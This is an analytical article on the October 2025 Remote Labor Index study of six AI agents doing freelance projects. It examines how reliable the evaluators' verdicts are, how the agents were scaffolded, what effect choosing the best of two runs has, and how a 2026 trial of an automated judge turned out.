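# How six AI agents ranked in the October 2025 Remote Labor Index study, from Manus to Gemini 2.5 Pro

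## The study and its six results

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) tests whether AI systems can do paid freelance work from start to finish. It consists of 240 projects, such as product animations, floor plans and browser games, each already completed by a human professional. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organization, built the test with Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers. In October 2025 they published results for six AI systems, all of which scored low. The rates below come from *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), and the project counts in the last column are calculated from those rates.

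| Agent | Maker | Type | Published rate | Projects completed, of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | Butterfly Effect | Agent product | 2.5% | 6 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | Plain model | 2.1% | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | Plain model | 2.1% | 5 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | Plain model | 1.7% | 4 |
| ChatGPT agent | OpenAI | Agent product | 1.3% | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | Plain model | 0.8% | 2 |

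The published rate is what the researchers call the automation rate: the share of projects on which human evaluators judged the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. With 240 projects, each success adds 1/240, or about 0.42 percentage points, so only certain rates are possible:

6/240 = 2.50%; 5/240 = 2.08%; 4/240 = 1.67%; 3/240 = 1.25%; 2/240 = 0.83%.

Rounded to one decimal, these are the figures in the table. Scale AI's public leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, confirms five of them: 2.50% for Manus, 2.08% for Sonnet 4.5, 1.67% for GPT-5, 1.25% for ChatGPT agent and 0.83% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The leaderboard omits Grok 4, but a chart in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from July 2026, shows it at 2.08%. Together, the six agents made 1,440 attempts and succeeded 25 times, though not necessarily on 25 different projects, since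 two agents can succeed at the same one. Manus succeeded at four more projects than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which ranked last.

The researchers almost certainly scored the agents on all 240 projects, although both the paper and the leaderboard describe the scoring set as the 230 private ones. The other 10 were released to the public, and the 230 were kept private so that developers could not train their models on them. Scale lists scores of 2.50% and 2.08%, which match 6 and 5 projects out of 240. Out of 230, the same counts would give 2.61% and 2.17%, and no whole number of projects would give 2.50%. A later report also supports a total of 240. When evaluators managed to score a newer model, Claude Fable 5, on only part of the set, the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *AI打工大排行* (2026), gave that part as 218 of 240 projects.

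The best score is now 41.3%, according to the benchmark table on Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2*. Anthropic introduced that model on 9 November 2026 in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. In July the record was still 15.8%, which the Center for AI Safety reported for Claude Fable 5.

### Agents, products and plain models

The "type" column needs some explanation, because the six entries are not all the same sort of thing.

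A language model such as GPT-5 takes in text and images and produces text. It cannot open a spreadsheet, run a program or save a video by itself. To do these things it needs a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, files and instructions and runs it in a loop. On each turn, the model chooses an action, such as running a few lines of code, and the scaffold carries it out and returns the result. The model then uses that result to choose its next action. The model and scaffold together make an agent, which works this way until it hands in a deliverable, meaning the files that a client would receive.

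Manus and ChatGPT agent are agent products, sold as finished services with a scaffold that the maker has already built and tuned. Mazeika and colleagues call them integrated agents. The other four entries are general-purpose models that the researchers placed in a scaffold themselves. One type of scaffold lets the model type commands, and the other also lets it see a screen and operate a mouse. People sometimes loosely call these four "base models", but that term usually means a model before the training that turns it into an assistant.

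Each row of the table therefore scores a combination of model and scaffold. Grok 4's score of five projects came from running it in one particular scaffold, and might have been different with another. Of the two agent products, Manus came first and the other came fifth, one place below GPT-5, a plain model from the same company, so being a finished product doesn't by itself explain Manus's lead.

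### Why the researchers built it

By 2025, AI models were scoring very well on tests of knowledge and reasoning, but it was hard to tell what those scores meant for people's jobs. Mazeika and colleagues set out to fill that gap. They argue that most existing tests of agents measured one skill at a time, typically software engineering or basic computer use. The closest predecessor was GDPval, an OpenAI test of tasks from many professions, on which models were already near human level at things like writing and web search. Mazeika and colleagues read that result as evidence that AI could help workers a good deal, but it didn't show whether an agent could complete a whole commission in a worker's place.

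The Remote Labor Index researchers collected whole commissions. They wanted a fixed set of real projects with real prices that policymakers and the public could use to track automation over the years.

### What a project contains

Every project has three parts: a written brief describing the work, a folder of input files, and the human deliverable, which is the finished work a professional produced. That professional supplied all three parts and in most cases also reported how long the job took and what it cost. The agent gets the brief and the input files. The evaluators also get the human deliverable and compare the agent's work with it.

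One of the briefs that the researchers printed in full asks for five short 3D animations to market a new design of earbuds. The clips must show the silicone tips, the charging case, the left and right markings, and the product's one unusual feature, a stem that comes off so the user can swap the battery. The client supplies five still images: the earbuds from the back, the front and the top, the battery swap, and the case. The client expects five video files in return, along with the 3D models of the earbuds and the case.

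This task is much harder than producing an attractive picture of earbuds. It requires working out their three-dimensional shape from a few photographs, building a model that looks right from every side, and then animating and rendering it. An error in the model will show up in every clip. The client also asked for the model files, so a plausible-looking video is not enough.

Another, larger brief requires three bathroom designs and six furniture layouts for an apartment, plus lighting, electrical and floor-finish plans for the chosen layout. The source material is a scanned floor plan, site photos and some extra measurements. Some briefs are smaller. One requires an interactive dashboard on world happiness data, with a map and a linked chart, built from a single spreadsheet.

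Most of the projects came from Upwork, an online freelance marketplace. The researchers posted a job for each category of work they thought suitable and bought samples of past work from the people they hired, at an average price of $41. The 358 freelancers had an average of 89 earlier jobs and 2,341 hours of work on the platform. They supplied 550 projects, and the researchers discarded more than half in review, for instance because a project depended on contact with the client or its files would not open in the viewing software. In the remaining projects, they blurred clients' faces and replaced company names and logos with invented ones.

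That route yielded 207 projects. Another 7 came from freelancers whom the researchers hired for work outside Upwork's categories, and 33 came from digital work that the researchers found online and used with the creators' permission. These add up to 247, seven more than the final 240. The researchers removed some projects in a last round of cleaning, which presumably accounts for the difference.

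The advantage of buying past work is that most of these jobs had a client who paid for the result. But freelancers who sell samples of their work are likely to pick pieces they are proud of, so the human standard in the RLI could be somewhat higher than what an average client gets, though nobody has measured this.

### How large the projects are

The professionals took an average of 28.9 hours to complete a project, at an average cost of $632.60. The typical project was much smaller, with medians of 11.5 hours and $200, because a minority of very large jobs, of up to 450 hours and $22,500, raised the averages. In total, the projects took more than 6,000 hours and cost $143,991.

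Freelancers reported these figures themselves and often rounded them. Costs are available for 95% of the projects and times for 84%. Professionals who had no client payment to report estimated a fair price for redoing the work from scratch. These limitations affect any estimate of the dollar value of what the agents achieved, but not the automation rate, which counts a $50 job and a $5,000 job equally.

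The jobs in the study are similar in length to ordinary freelance jobs. Their average completion time was about the same as that of 275 jobs completed by a random sample of 60 Upwork freelancers, and more than twice that of the earlier tests the researchers compared.

The projects match the market less closely in the kinds of work they cover. They span 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, and the largest groups are video and animation, 3D modeling, graphic design, game development, audio and architecture. Mazeika and colleagues argue, probably rightly, that this mix is closer to the real market than that of older tests, which concentrated on software, research and writing. But they characterized the market by sorting the names of Upwork's categories, without weighting each category by its number of jobs. They acknowledge in an appendix that the market leans more toward software when counted by jobs,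 and software is among the things models were already relatively good at.

### The work left out

More than half of Upwork's categories are absent, then, and the reasons for leaving them out bear on what the scores mean.

The researchers left out work that does not suit a fixed test, including jobs that depend on contact with a client, such as tutoring, or on a team, such as project management. They also excluded physical work, such as local photography; work whose results take months to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking; and work that evaluators could not view in a web browser, such as desktop software. They excluded most legal categories because the documents contain personal information.

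The researchers left out most writing for a different reason. AI could already do many of the projects in Upwork's "Content Writing" category, and the researchers thought that including them would provide little information. They dropped that category and related ones, including business writing and marketing copy. None of Upwork's four writing categories appears in the final set. The researchers applied this rule only to whole categories. They did not remove individual projects that a model could solve from the remaining categories, and some report writing is still included under other headings.

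Leaving out writing projects is reasonable for a test meant to track progress over several years, because projects that every agent completes don't help tell agents apart. But it also means the researchers removed a part of the freelance market where AI was strong before measuring how much of the work AI could do. If they had included writing, all six rates would very likely have been higher, and the order might have been different.

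The other exclusions probably work in the opposite direction. An agent that cannot finish an animation from a clear written brief is unlikely to do better on a team or with a client who keeps changing his mind. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (2026), Florian Brand and Greg Burnham of the research group Epoch AI argue that even an excellent score on the RLI or two similar tests would not show that AI could take over an entire profession, because the tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained. Mazeika and colleagues agree that an agent with a perfect score might still do worse than people at the kinds of work they left out.

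The published data provide no good way to tell which of these effects is larger, so it is risky to read 2.5% as the share of remote work that AI could do in 2025. Mazeika and colleagues come close to this reading in the caption to their main chart, where they take the six rates to show that most economically valuable remote work was far beyond the agents' abilities. That may well have been true in October 2025, but the rates cover only 240 projects, most of them heavy on design and media and none from the writing categories. The wider claim needs evidence about the rest of the market, which the study did not collect.

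## How evaluators decided that a project was done

For each of the 25 successes in the table, evaluators opened a folder of files and decided that a client would have accepted them. They followed the same steps for every deliverable, including GPT-5's attempt at the earbud animations, which they rejected.

### From hand-in to verdict

Before GPT-5 started work, the researchers gave it a list of the file formats that their viewing platform could open. The platform is a website where evaluators can browse a folder and view dozens of file types, including video, spreadsheets, 3D models and architectural drawings. It can also run browser games. An evaluator could watch the earbud clips and inspect the 3D models without 3D software. The platform handled some formats less well, such as Photoshop files with complex layer effects.

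The evaluator read the brief, looked at the client's five photographs and the professional's finished work, and then turned to the AI's files. For fewer than 20 of the projects, the platform also displayed a note with special instructions. Some of these notes told the evaluator to ignore extras that the professional had made but that the brief did not request. The evaluator then wrote a justification and chose one of three verdicts:

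1. The AI's work falls short of the professional's, and a reasonable client would turn it down.
2. The AI's work satisfies the brief as well as the professional's, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. The AI's work meets the standard for verdict 2 and is better overall than the professional's.

Verdicts 2 and 3 count as successes.

To keep personal taste out of the decision, evaluators had to ask how a "reasonable client" who had commissioned the work would react to it. The researchers trained them with videos and written instructions, and told them not to hold the AI to a higher standard than the professional. If the human deliverable had a small flaw or lacked a minor component, the AI's work could have similar faults and still pass. The training also covered typical AI mistakes, such as nonsense text in images and objects that look different from one file to the next.

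A client might well accept work that is slightly worse than the professional's, but none of the three verdicts covers this case. Verdict 1 is for work the client would reject, and verdict 2 is for work as good as the professional's. Evaluators presumably used their own judgment. There can't have been many such cases in 2025, but a few would be enough to affect a ranking based on two to six successes.

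Three evaluators judged each deliverable independently, and the majority decided. Elsewhere, Mazeika and colleagues give the number as two or three, probably because a third vote cannot change the result once the first two agree. They describe the evaluators as trained workers and subject experts, while Scale AI calls them all trained experts. Neither says how often evaluators judged work in their own field, such as an architect judging floor plans.

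The researchers asked evaluators to spend at most 20 minutes on each deliverable, and evaluators took 11.4 minutes on average. If they found a flaw that made the work unusable, they were told to stop and fail the project. For example, if a client needed five clips and the main one wouldn't play, the evaluator didn't have to review the other four.

### Why the researchers gave up rubrics

Many AI tests use a rubric, which is a list of requirements that a judge checks one by one. A rubric for the earbuds might include five video files, a visible charging case and a stem that comes off. The researchers tried writing a rubric for each project, but found that a deliverable could satisfy every item and still fall below professional standards. This happened especially in design, where much of what makes work good is hard to write down in advance. They switched to a single overall judgment, much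 as reviewers assess scientific papers and grant applications. This was also quicker, because an evaluator could go straight to a serious problem.

There is good evidence from software that written checks can be too generous. In the 2025 *Research Update* from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, the AI model Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed tests written by a project's own maintainers on 38% of a set of programming tasks. But when METR researchers reviewed some of the code by hand, none of it was ready to use as it stood. Success is relatively easy to test in software, so a checklist for an animation would probably miss even more.

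However, overall judgments are not always more accurate. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of AI agents and their tests, describes StartupBench, a benchmark whose AI judge agreed with experts more often when it considered each rubric item in a separate session than when it gave one overall verdict. This may not hold for human judges, and the survey still treats expert judgment as the reference for open-ended work.

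Dropping the rubrics also made the verdicts harder for outsiders to check. Brand and Burnham complain that little is known about how the evaluators made their comparisons, including whether they thought like a paying customer or went by surface appearance. The training instructions partly address this complaint, because they go well beyond telling people to imagine a client, but they show only what the evaluators were supposed to do. A more direct test would be to show some of the AI deliverables to the clients who commissioned the original work, but the researchers don't report doing this.

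### How far errors could move the ranking

Evaluators can mistakenly approve work that a client would refuse, or reject work that a client would accept. Either mistake could easily change the ranking, because most adjacent agents in the table are one project apart. If evaluators wrongly rejected two of Grok 4's deliverables, it should have had seven successes and ranked first.

The researchers guarded well against false approvals by rechecking every deliverable that evaluators had rated at least as good as the professional's. This was feasible because there were so few. They don't report how many approvals they overturned, but the 25 successes that remain are probably sound.

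The study's check for wrongful rejections was much smaller. Two authors picked 50 projects at random and judged one AI deliverable from each themselves. They found no case in which evaluators had wrongly preferred the human's work, and concluded with 95% confidence that the rate of such errors was at most 5.8%.

That bound comes from a short calculation. Suppose that a share p of the rejections is wrong. A randomly chosen rejection is then correct with probability 1 − p, and 50 of them are all correct with probability (1 − p)^50. The bound is the value of p at which a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

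(1 − p)^50 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058.

With any higher error rate, 50 clean checks would be even less likely.

Evaluators rejected 234 of Manus's deliverables. If 5.8% of those rejections were wrong, they missed about 14 successes, more than twice the six that put Manus in first place. The check therefore cannot rule out errors that would reorder the whole table. It is weaker still for any single agent, because the 50 deliverables came from all six. If they were spread evenly, each agent had about eight, and finding no errors in eight deliverables only limits an agent's error rate to 31%.

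These are upper limits, and the true number of missed successes is probably far lower, but even a few could matter. If evaluators had wrongly rejected 1% of deliverables, or about two per agent, a check of 50 would still have had a 61% chance of finding none. If Manus's 234 rejections included only one missed success, a recheck would have had to cover 223 of them to have a 95% chance of finding it.

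Rechecking only the deliverables on which evaluators disagreed would take less work, since a missed success is most likely to be among those. The researchers may have done some of this already, because their description of the audit could mean that they reviewed every vote in the AI's favor, including cases where one evaluator approved the work and two rejected it. However, their stated aim was to remove false approvals.

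The 5.8% figure is the share of checked verdicts that were wrong, although the researchers call it a "false negative rate", which usually means the share of good work that judges wrongly reject. At the published success rates, a random sample of 50 deliverables would contain about one success, far too few to measure how well evaluators recognized good work.

Most of the rejections were clear-cut. The researchers attribute the short evaluation times to glaring errors in many AI deliverables, such as an eight-second video for a client who had asked for eight minutes. Rejecting such work takes little time or expertise. As AI work improves, they expect judging to take longer and evaluators to agree less often, and they suggest using more experienced evaluators and longer time limits when that happens.

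Even if 5.8% of the 1,415 rejections were wrong, the six agents would have succeeded on only about 107 of 1,440 attempts, or 7.4%, so there is good reason to believe that all six did badly. Their ranking is less certain because it depends on the few deliverables that came close to passing.

### What 94.4% agreement means

Mazeika and colleagues revised the evaluators' instructions and audited their work until agreement on a random subset of projects reached at least 85%. They report that with the final instructions, evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time on whether an agent had completed a project.

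Evaluators can easily reach near-unanimous agreement when almost every deliverable fails. An evaluator who rejected every deliverable without opening any files would have matched the final verdict 98% of the time.

Random approval gives a similar result. Suppose that two evaluators each approve 2.5% of deliverables, chosen by chance. They agree whenever both approve or both reject, which happens with probability

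0.025² + 0.975² ≈ 0.951.

Two evaluators who each approved 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time, slightly more often than the real evaluators, who agreed 94.4% of the time. The raw percentage therefore can't show whether the real evaluators judged carefully or agreed by chance. If they approved more than 2.5% of the projects they saw, chance agreement would be lower than 95%, and their 94.4% would be stronger evidence of careful judging.

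The usual remedy is a chance-corrected measure such as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they agree perfectly:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The study does not report Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, or how often individual evaluators approved a deliverable, which anyone else would need to calculate it. Kappa depends heavily on that approval rate. If each evaluator approved 3% of deliverables, 94.4% agreement would give a kappa of 0.04, barely better than chance. If each approved 5%, kappa would be 0.41, which is moderate.

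Kappa can also be misleading when one outcome is much more common than the other. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, give an example in which three people classified 57 medical trials by whether they had randomized individuals or communities. Almost all the answers were "individuals". Raw agreement was 84%, yet kappa was only 0.04. AC1, a measure that estimates chance agreement differently, was 0.88, and Zec and colleagues recommend using it instead.

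For the Remote Labor Index, AC1, a chance-corrected measure of agreement between evaluators, would be about 0.94 whether they approved 3% or 5% of deliverables. This high value mostly reflects agreement about failures. The ranking depends on approvals, but the researchers don't report how often a second evaluator approved a deliverable that the first had approved. The reliability of the verdicts that determined the order is therefore unknown.

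Evaluators disagreed in 5.6% of cases. If this is the share of evaluator pairs who split between pass and fail, and it held for all 1,440 deliverables, two evaluators would have split on about 81 of them, more than three times the number of final successes. A majority vote settles such cases, but a different third evaluator might have changed some of the results.

The 94.4% also should not be compared with the agreement rate for OpenAI's GDPval. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) reports that human experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time. But the best model in that study equaled or beat the professional on 47.6% of tasks, so an expert could not do well by giving the same answer every time. The lower agreement rate may therefore be due to harder decisions rather than worse judges.

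### Whether evaluators knew whose work they were judging

GDPval also did more to hide who had made each deliverable. Experts compared unlabeled deliverables, with the models' names removed from the file names, and spent more than an hour on each comparison. Some models may still have been recognizable. Grok, for example, occasionally referred to itself by name.

In the Remote Labor Index, evaluators knew which deliverable was the human's because their instructions labeled it the reference and the standard for judging the AI's work. Knowing this might have made them harsher on the AI's work, especially after training that highlighted common AI mistakes. But any such bias would have applied to all six agents, so it is more likely to have lowered every score than to have changed the ranking.

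Mazeika and colleagues don't say whether they hid the agents' names from evaluators. In the separate head-to-head comparisons between agents, the instructions call the two deliverables only AD-1 and AD-2, and the researchers randomized which came first. They may well have used neutral labels for the pass-or-fail verdicts too. There is no evidence that evaluators favored any agent, but the gaps between agents were so small that a slight preference in one or two borderline cases could have changed the ranking.

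### The 2026 trial of an automated judge

With two human evaluators spending 11.4 minutes each on every deliverable, judging the six agents' work would have taken about 550 hours. In 2026 the Center for AI Safety tested whether an AI agent could do the judging instead. The agent opened both deliverables in real applications, inspected them and decided whether a client would accept the AI-made one.

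The researchers tuned the judge on four models released after the original study: Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Manus 1.6 Max. Human evaluators had approved 3.3% of these models' work overall, and the researchers set the judge's passing threshold so that it approved about the same share. They then used the judge on two newer models with the same threshold. The project counts below are calculated from the published rates.

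| Model | Approved by human evaluators | Approved by the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% (15 projects) | 17.9% (43 projects) |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% (20 projects) | 18.8% (45 projects) |

The automated judge approved nearly three times as many of GPT-5.5's projects as human evaluators did, and more than twice as many of Opus 4.8's. Its approval rate had matched the human rate on older models, but it was not reliable on these better ones.

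The automated judge did much better at ranking the models. The rank correlation between its scores and the human ones was 0.90, where 1 would mean an identical order. The Center for AI Safety concludes that such a judge can track relative progress but cannot replace people in measuring how much work an AI can do. Its use for tracking relative progress is also doubtful when the scores are as close as they were in October 2025. Human evaluators put GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 five projects apart, while the judge put them only two apart.

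Automated grading has had similar problems in other benchmarks. In *Finch* (2025), a benchmark of finance and accounting work, human evaluators rejected about a quarter of the deliverables that an automated judge had passed. The automated grader for GDPval came closer to human performance, agreeing with experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. The *GDPval* paper nevertheless does not consider the grader a full substitute for experts.

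The Center for AI Safety attributes its judge's errors to difficulty operating professional software, which also makes the projects hard for AI. For the apartment project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of the redesigned bathroom. The client had asked for an image rendered from a 3D model, but GPT-5.5 had made the picture with an image generator, and its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge that looks only at the picture would rate the work too highly. Human evaluators can open the model in the browser and see the problem if they reach that file within their 20 minutes.

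## How each of the six agents was run

The researchers ran the six agents under different conditions. They used Manus and ChatGPT agent much as a customer would. They ran Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in a command-line scaffold with extra tools for making images, speech and video. Sonnet 4.5 worked on a virtual desktop, with some instructions that no other agent received. They also ran GPT-5 on the virtual desktop, but it did worse there, and the ranking doesn't include that run.

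The table covers all seven runs. Mazeika and colleagues describe the setups. The version labels come from Scale AI's leaderboard, which has no row for Grok 4.

| Agent | Version label | Setup | Tools | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | Manus 1.0 | Finished product | Built into the product | Base prompt |
| Grok 4 | None | OpenHands (command line) | Shell, Python, browser; image, speech and video generators | Base prompt; where to save files; when to use the generators |
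| Sonnet 4.5 | claude-4-5-Sonnet | Scale AI's computer-use scaffold | Screen, mouse and keyboard; file editor; shell | Desktop prompt; check work by screenshot; extended context handling |
| GPT-5, ranked run | gpt-5-2025-08-07 | OpenHands | Same as Grok 4 | Same as Grok 4 |
| GPT-5, unranked run | None | Scale AI's computer-use scaffold | Same as Sonnet 4.5 | Desktop prompt |
| ChatGPT agent | None | Finished product | Built into the product | Base prompt |
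| Gemini 2.5 Pro | gemini-2.5-pro-preview-06-05 | OpenHands | Same as Grok 4 | Same as Grok 4 |

The base prompt is a few sentences instructing the agent to read the brief, make only what the brief describes, ask no questions, and send a download link to a zip file of the results. Manus and ChatGPT agent received only this prompt, plus the project files and list of file formats that every agent received, so their makers determined everything else about how they worked.

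Some of these differences were unavoidable. The researchers ran Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in OpenHands because they classed both models as not supporting computer use, which means operating a screen with a mouse and keyboard. GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 did support it, so the desktop scaffold was their default.

Other differences arose because Mazeika and colleagues wanted to measure each agent at its best. They say they tuned prompts and standardized tools to assess peak capabilities fairly, but they put more of this effort into some agents than others. They gave Sonnet 4.5 tailored instructions and GPT-5 a choice of two scaffolds, and they describe nothing similar for Grok 4.

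### The command-line scaffold

OpenHands is free, open-source software that lets a model work like a programmer, by writing code, typing commands and browsing the web. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *OpenHands*, describe how it runs a task:

1. OpenHands starts a sandbox, which is an isolated Linux system where the model can run code without affecting the computer that hosts it. The project's files go into a folder inside the sandbox.
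2. OpenHands sends the model its instructions and a log of every action and result so far.
3. The model replies with an action, such as a shell command, some Python code or a click in the browser.
4. A server inside the sandbox carries out the action and returns the result, which might be a program's output, an error message or the contents of a web page.
5. OpenHands adds the action and the result to the log and goes back to step 2. The loop ends when the model declares that it has finished.

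For the earbud project, a model in this scaffold could write a script that builds the earbuds out of simple shapes, run it, and use any error messages to fix it. Noticing that the finished earbuds looked wrong would be harder, because error messages appear automatically but the model has to decide to inspect an image. In the 2024 version of OpenHands, it could do so through browser screenshots or a built-in function that passes an image file to a model that describes it.

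Natural voice-overs and realistic film clips are hard to produce with code alone, so the researchers also gave the models OpenAI's gpt-image-1 for images and tts-1 for speech, and a preview version of Google's Veo 3 for video. They prompted the models to use these tools whenever a project needed them, to read the documentation first, and to wait at least 300 seconds before giving up on a tool.

Brand and Burnham point out that the prompt pushed models strongly toward the supplied tools, so in practice Veo, Google's video generator, made the videos, and the deliverables had its weaknesses, such as inaccurate text. When Grok 4 submitted a video, evaluators may have been judging Veo as much as Grok 4.

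Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were run with the same generators, prompt and scaffold, so their scores of five, four and two projects are the fairest comparison of models in the study. GPT-5 still had a small advantage, because its four projects came from the better of two runs.

### The computer-use scaffold

Scale AI built the desktop scaffold. Each session ran on a cloud Linux desktop that the researchers rented through Scrapybara, which hosts virtual desktops for AI agents. The model could take screenshots and control the mouse and keyboard, view and edit files directly, and run shell commands.

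The loop resembles the one in OpenHands, except that the model often works from a screenshot. The model requests an action, such as a click at a particular position. The scaffold translates the request into a standard operation, carries it out on the desktop and returns the result. In Scrapybara's own version of this loop, the run ends when the model sends a message without requesting another action. Scale AI's scaffold probably stopped in a similar way.

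In principle, a model using this desktop could do more than a model in OpenHands. It could still write scripts in the shell, but it could also open the earbuds in a 3D program, turn them around and see that the stem was in the wrong place. However, operating a program through screenshots takes many steps, and the model may not notice a misplaced click.

Much of the desktop prompt consists of practical instructions on which folder to work in, what to do if the model cannot find the input files, and which function to call if the system blocks it from saving. The researchers presumably added these instructions because such problems had come up in earlier runs.

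Mazeika and colleagues made further changes for Sonnet 4.5, based partly on advice from its early users. They told it to take screenshots of its files and inspect them, to check any code for errors, and not to fill the disk with notes to itself. They also set up its context management to handle more than a million tokens, the word fragments that models process. A model can only take in a limited amount at once, and a long session full of screenshots can exceed that limit.

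The instruction to check its work may well have helped Sonnet 4.5. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many of the agents' failures to being unable to check their work and fix mistakes, and in 2026 the Center for AI Safety found that results improved when a separate critic agent reviewed each deliverable. In the same desktop scaffold, GPT-5 completed two projects and Sonnet 4.5 completed five, but the study describes no such instructions for GPT-5. The prompt and the context handling could therefore explain some of that gap.

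It is also unclear whether Sonnet 4.5 had the media generators. Scale AI states on its leaderboard page, as it did in the version of 30 October 2025, that all agents had access to them. But Mazeika and colleagues describe adding them only to OpenHands. Their list of desktop tools includes no media generators, and neither of the desktop prompts they print mentions any. They say they added no further scaffolding instructions for Manus and ChatGPT agent.

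The paper is probably right, since it prints the prompts, while the leaderboard page summarizes the setup in a few lines. If so, Sonnet 4.5 tied for second place without the image generator that the three OpenHands runs had. The test includes logos and advertisements, so Sonnet 4.5 might have scored higher with an image generator.

### GPT-5's two runs

GPT-5 is the only model for which the study reports results in two scaffolds.

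| GPT-5 run | Published rate | Projects completed | Value of those projects | Elo score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 1.7% | 4 | $1,180 | 436.7 |
| Computer-use scaffold | 0.8% | 2 | $858 | 431.6 |

The Elo score is a relative rating that the researchers computed from head-to-head comparisons of deliverables, with the human professionals fixed at 1,000. A gap of 400 points corresponds to odds of 10 to 1, so the gap of 5.1 points between GPT-5's runs is tiny:

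1 / (1 + 10^(−5.1/400)) ≈ 0.507.

Evaluators comparing a deliverable from each run would be expected to prefer the OpenHands one 50.7% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues take the two runs as a sign that models could not yet make full use of a computer-use environment. That may be true, but the runs are weak evidence for it because the OpenHands run had a different prompt and, going by the paper, three media generators that the desktop run lacked. The image generator alone could have made GPT-5 do better in OpenHands. To test the effect of the desktop itself, the researchers would have had to give both runs the same tools.

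Chance could also explain the result. If GPT-5 would complete three projects on average in either scaffold, two independent runs, one in each, would still differ by two or more projects about half the time.

The ranking uses only GPT-5's OpenHands run, because Scale AI reports each agent's best performance, whichever environment it came from. In October 2025, GPT-5 was the only agent with two reported runs. It would have tied with Gemini 2.5 Pro for last place on its desktop run, and with ChatGPT agent on the average of the two.

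### Why the better of two runs scores too high

Choosing the better of two runs raises a model's expected score even if the setups are equally good. Each result is partly luck, and the better one is more likely to be the one with good luck. The size of this bonus follows from a simple identity. If X and Y are the numbers of projects completed in the two runs, then

max(X, Y) = (X + Y + |X − Y|) / 2.

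If GPT-5 completes three projects on average in each run, the expected value of the better run is three plus half the average gap between them. For two independent runs of 240 projects, that average gap is about 1.9, so

expected better score ≈ 3 + 1.9/2 ≈ 4.

The bonus therefore comes to about one project, as large as the gap between most agents ranked next to each other. An agent with the same ability and a single run would score three on average.

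The bonus was probably smaller, because both runs used the same model on the same projects. If GPT-5 can reliably build a simple data dashboard, for example, that project would count as a success in both runs and create no gap between them. Yang and Chen's *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) shows how such similarity changes the correction a leaderboard needs. In their example, choosing the best of 27 related versions of a model requires the same correction as choosing the best of 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how similar the versions are. If the versions had identical results, there would be no bonus. For GPT-5, a correlation of 0.5 between the runs would cut the expected bonus to about 0.7 of a project.

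An experiment on another leaderboard shows that even two tries can matter. Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking users to choose between pairs of answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that researchers entered two identical copies of a model without telling the organizers. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. A company that published only the higher score would have gained several places.

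The RLI researchers published both of GPT-5's scores and explained which one they had ranked. But the main table doesn't show that GPT-5 had two reported runs. It still finished behind Grok 4 and Sonnet 4.5, which had one each.

Luck also tends to inflate the top score, even when every model has one run. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated that the top scores on 14 benchmarks were between 0.09 and 3.86 percentage points too high. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 programming tasks, two models shared first place with 79.2%, and the estimated excess was 0.9 points. These figures don't carry over directly to the RLI, where the scores are much lower and the number of tasks is different, but the same reasoning applies to Manus, and its 2.5% is probably a little too high.

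### Limits on time and money

A session in the computer-use scaffold lasted at most one hour by default. The professionals took a median of 11.5 hours per project, but an agent can type a script far faster than a person. The limit matters more for work that takes the computer a long time. Rendering five earbud animations can use up much of an hour even if the model makes no mistakes, leaving it little time to watch the clips and correct them.

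The one-hour limit may have been the default of the hosting service, Scrapybara, which shuts down a virtual desktop after an hour unless the customer sets a different limit. Its documentation shows how to set three hours. Mazeika and colleagues don't report how many sessions ran out of time, so it is hard to tell how much the limit lowered the scores of GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5.

The budget was a much looser constraint. Scale AI lists a maximum of $30 per project, and Mazeika and colleagues report that every run stopped before exceeding it. The average deliverable cost $2.34 to generate, less than a tenth of the maximum and about 0.4% of the average price the professionals reported. At that average, all 1,440 ranked deliverables would have cost about $3,400.

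The low average spending suggests that agents usually stopped because they assessed the work as finished or reached a limit other than the budget. A bigger budget alone would probably not have changed much in 2025, because an agent that submits an unfinished animation as complete leaves the remaining $27 unspent.

### Dates and versions

Most of the work that put Manus in first place was older than two of the models it beat, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5. The researchers generated the vast majority of the Manus deliverables in June 2025 and some in September, and the results came out in October. GPT-5's version label is dated 7 August 2025, and Anthropic published the system card for Sonnet 4.5, a report on the model's abilities and safety, in September.

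This makes Manus's lead somewhat more impressive but the result harder to repeat. A company can change a finished product at any time, including the models inside it, so a customer who gave Manus the same brief in late October might have received different work. Scale AI labels the whole entry "Manus 1.0" and lists Manus 1.5 separately.

Scale AI's leaderboard lists the Gemini entry as a preview version from 5 June 2025, although the paper calls it only "Gemini 2.5 Pro".

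Mazeika and colleagues also tried a newer variant, Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, which Google released on 7 October 2025. According to the *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* (2025), Google built it on the June version of Gemini 2.5 Pro and trained it further in operating user interfaces. That training might have let it use the desktop scaffold, but the researchers found that it struggled there, and they kept the OpenHands run. They report no score for the variant.
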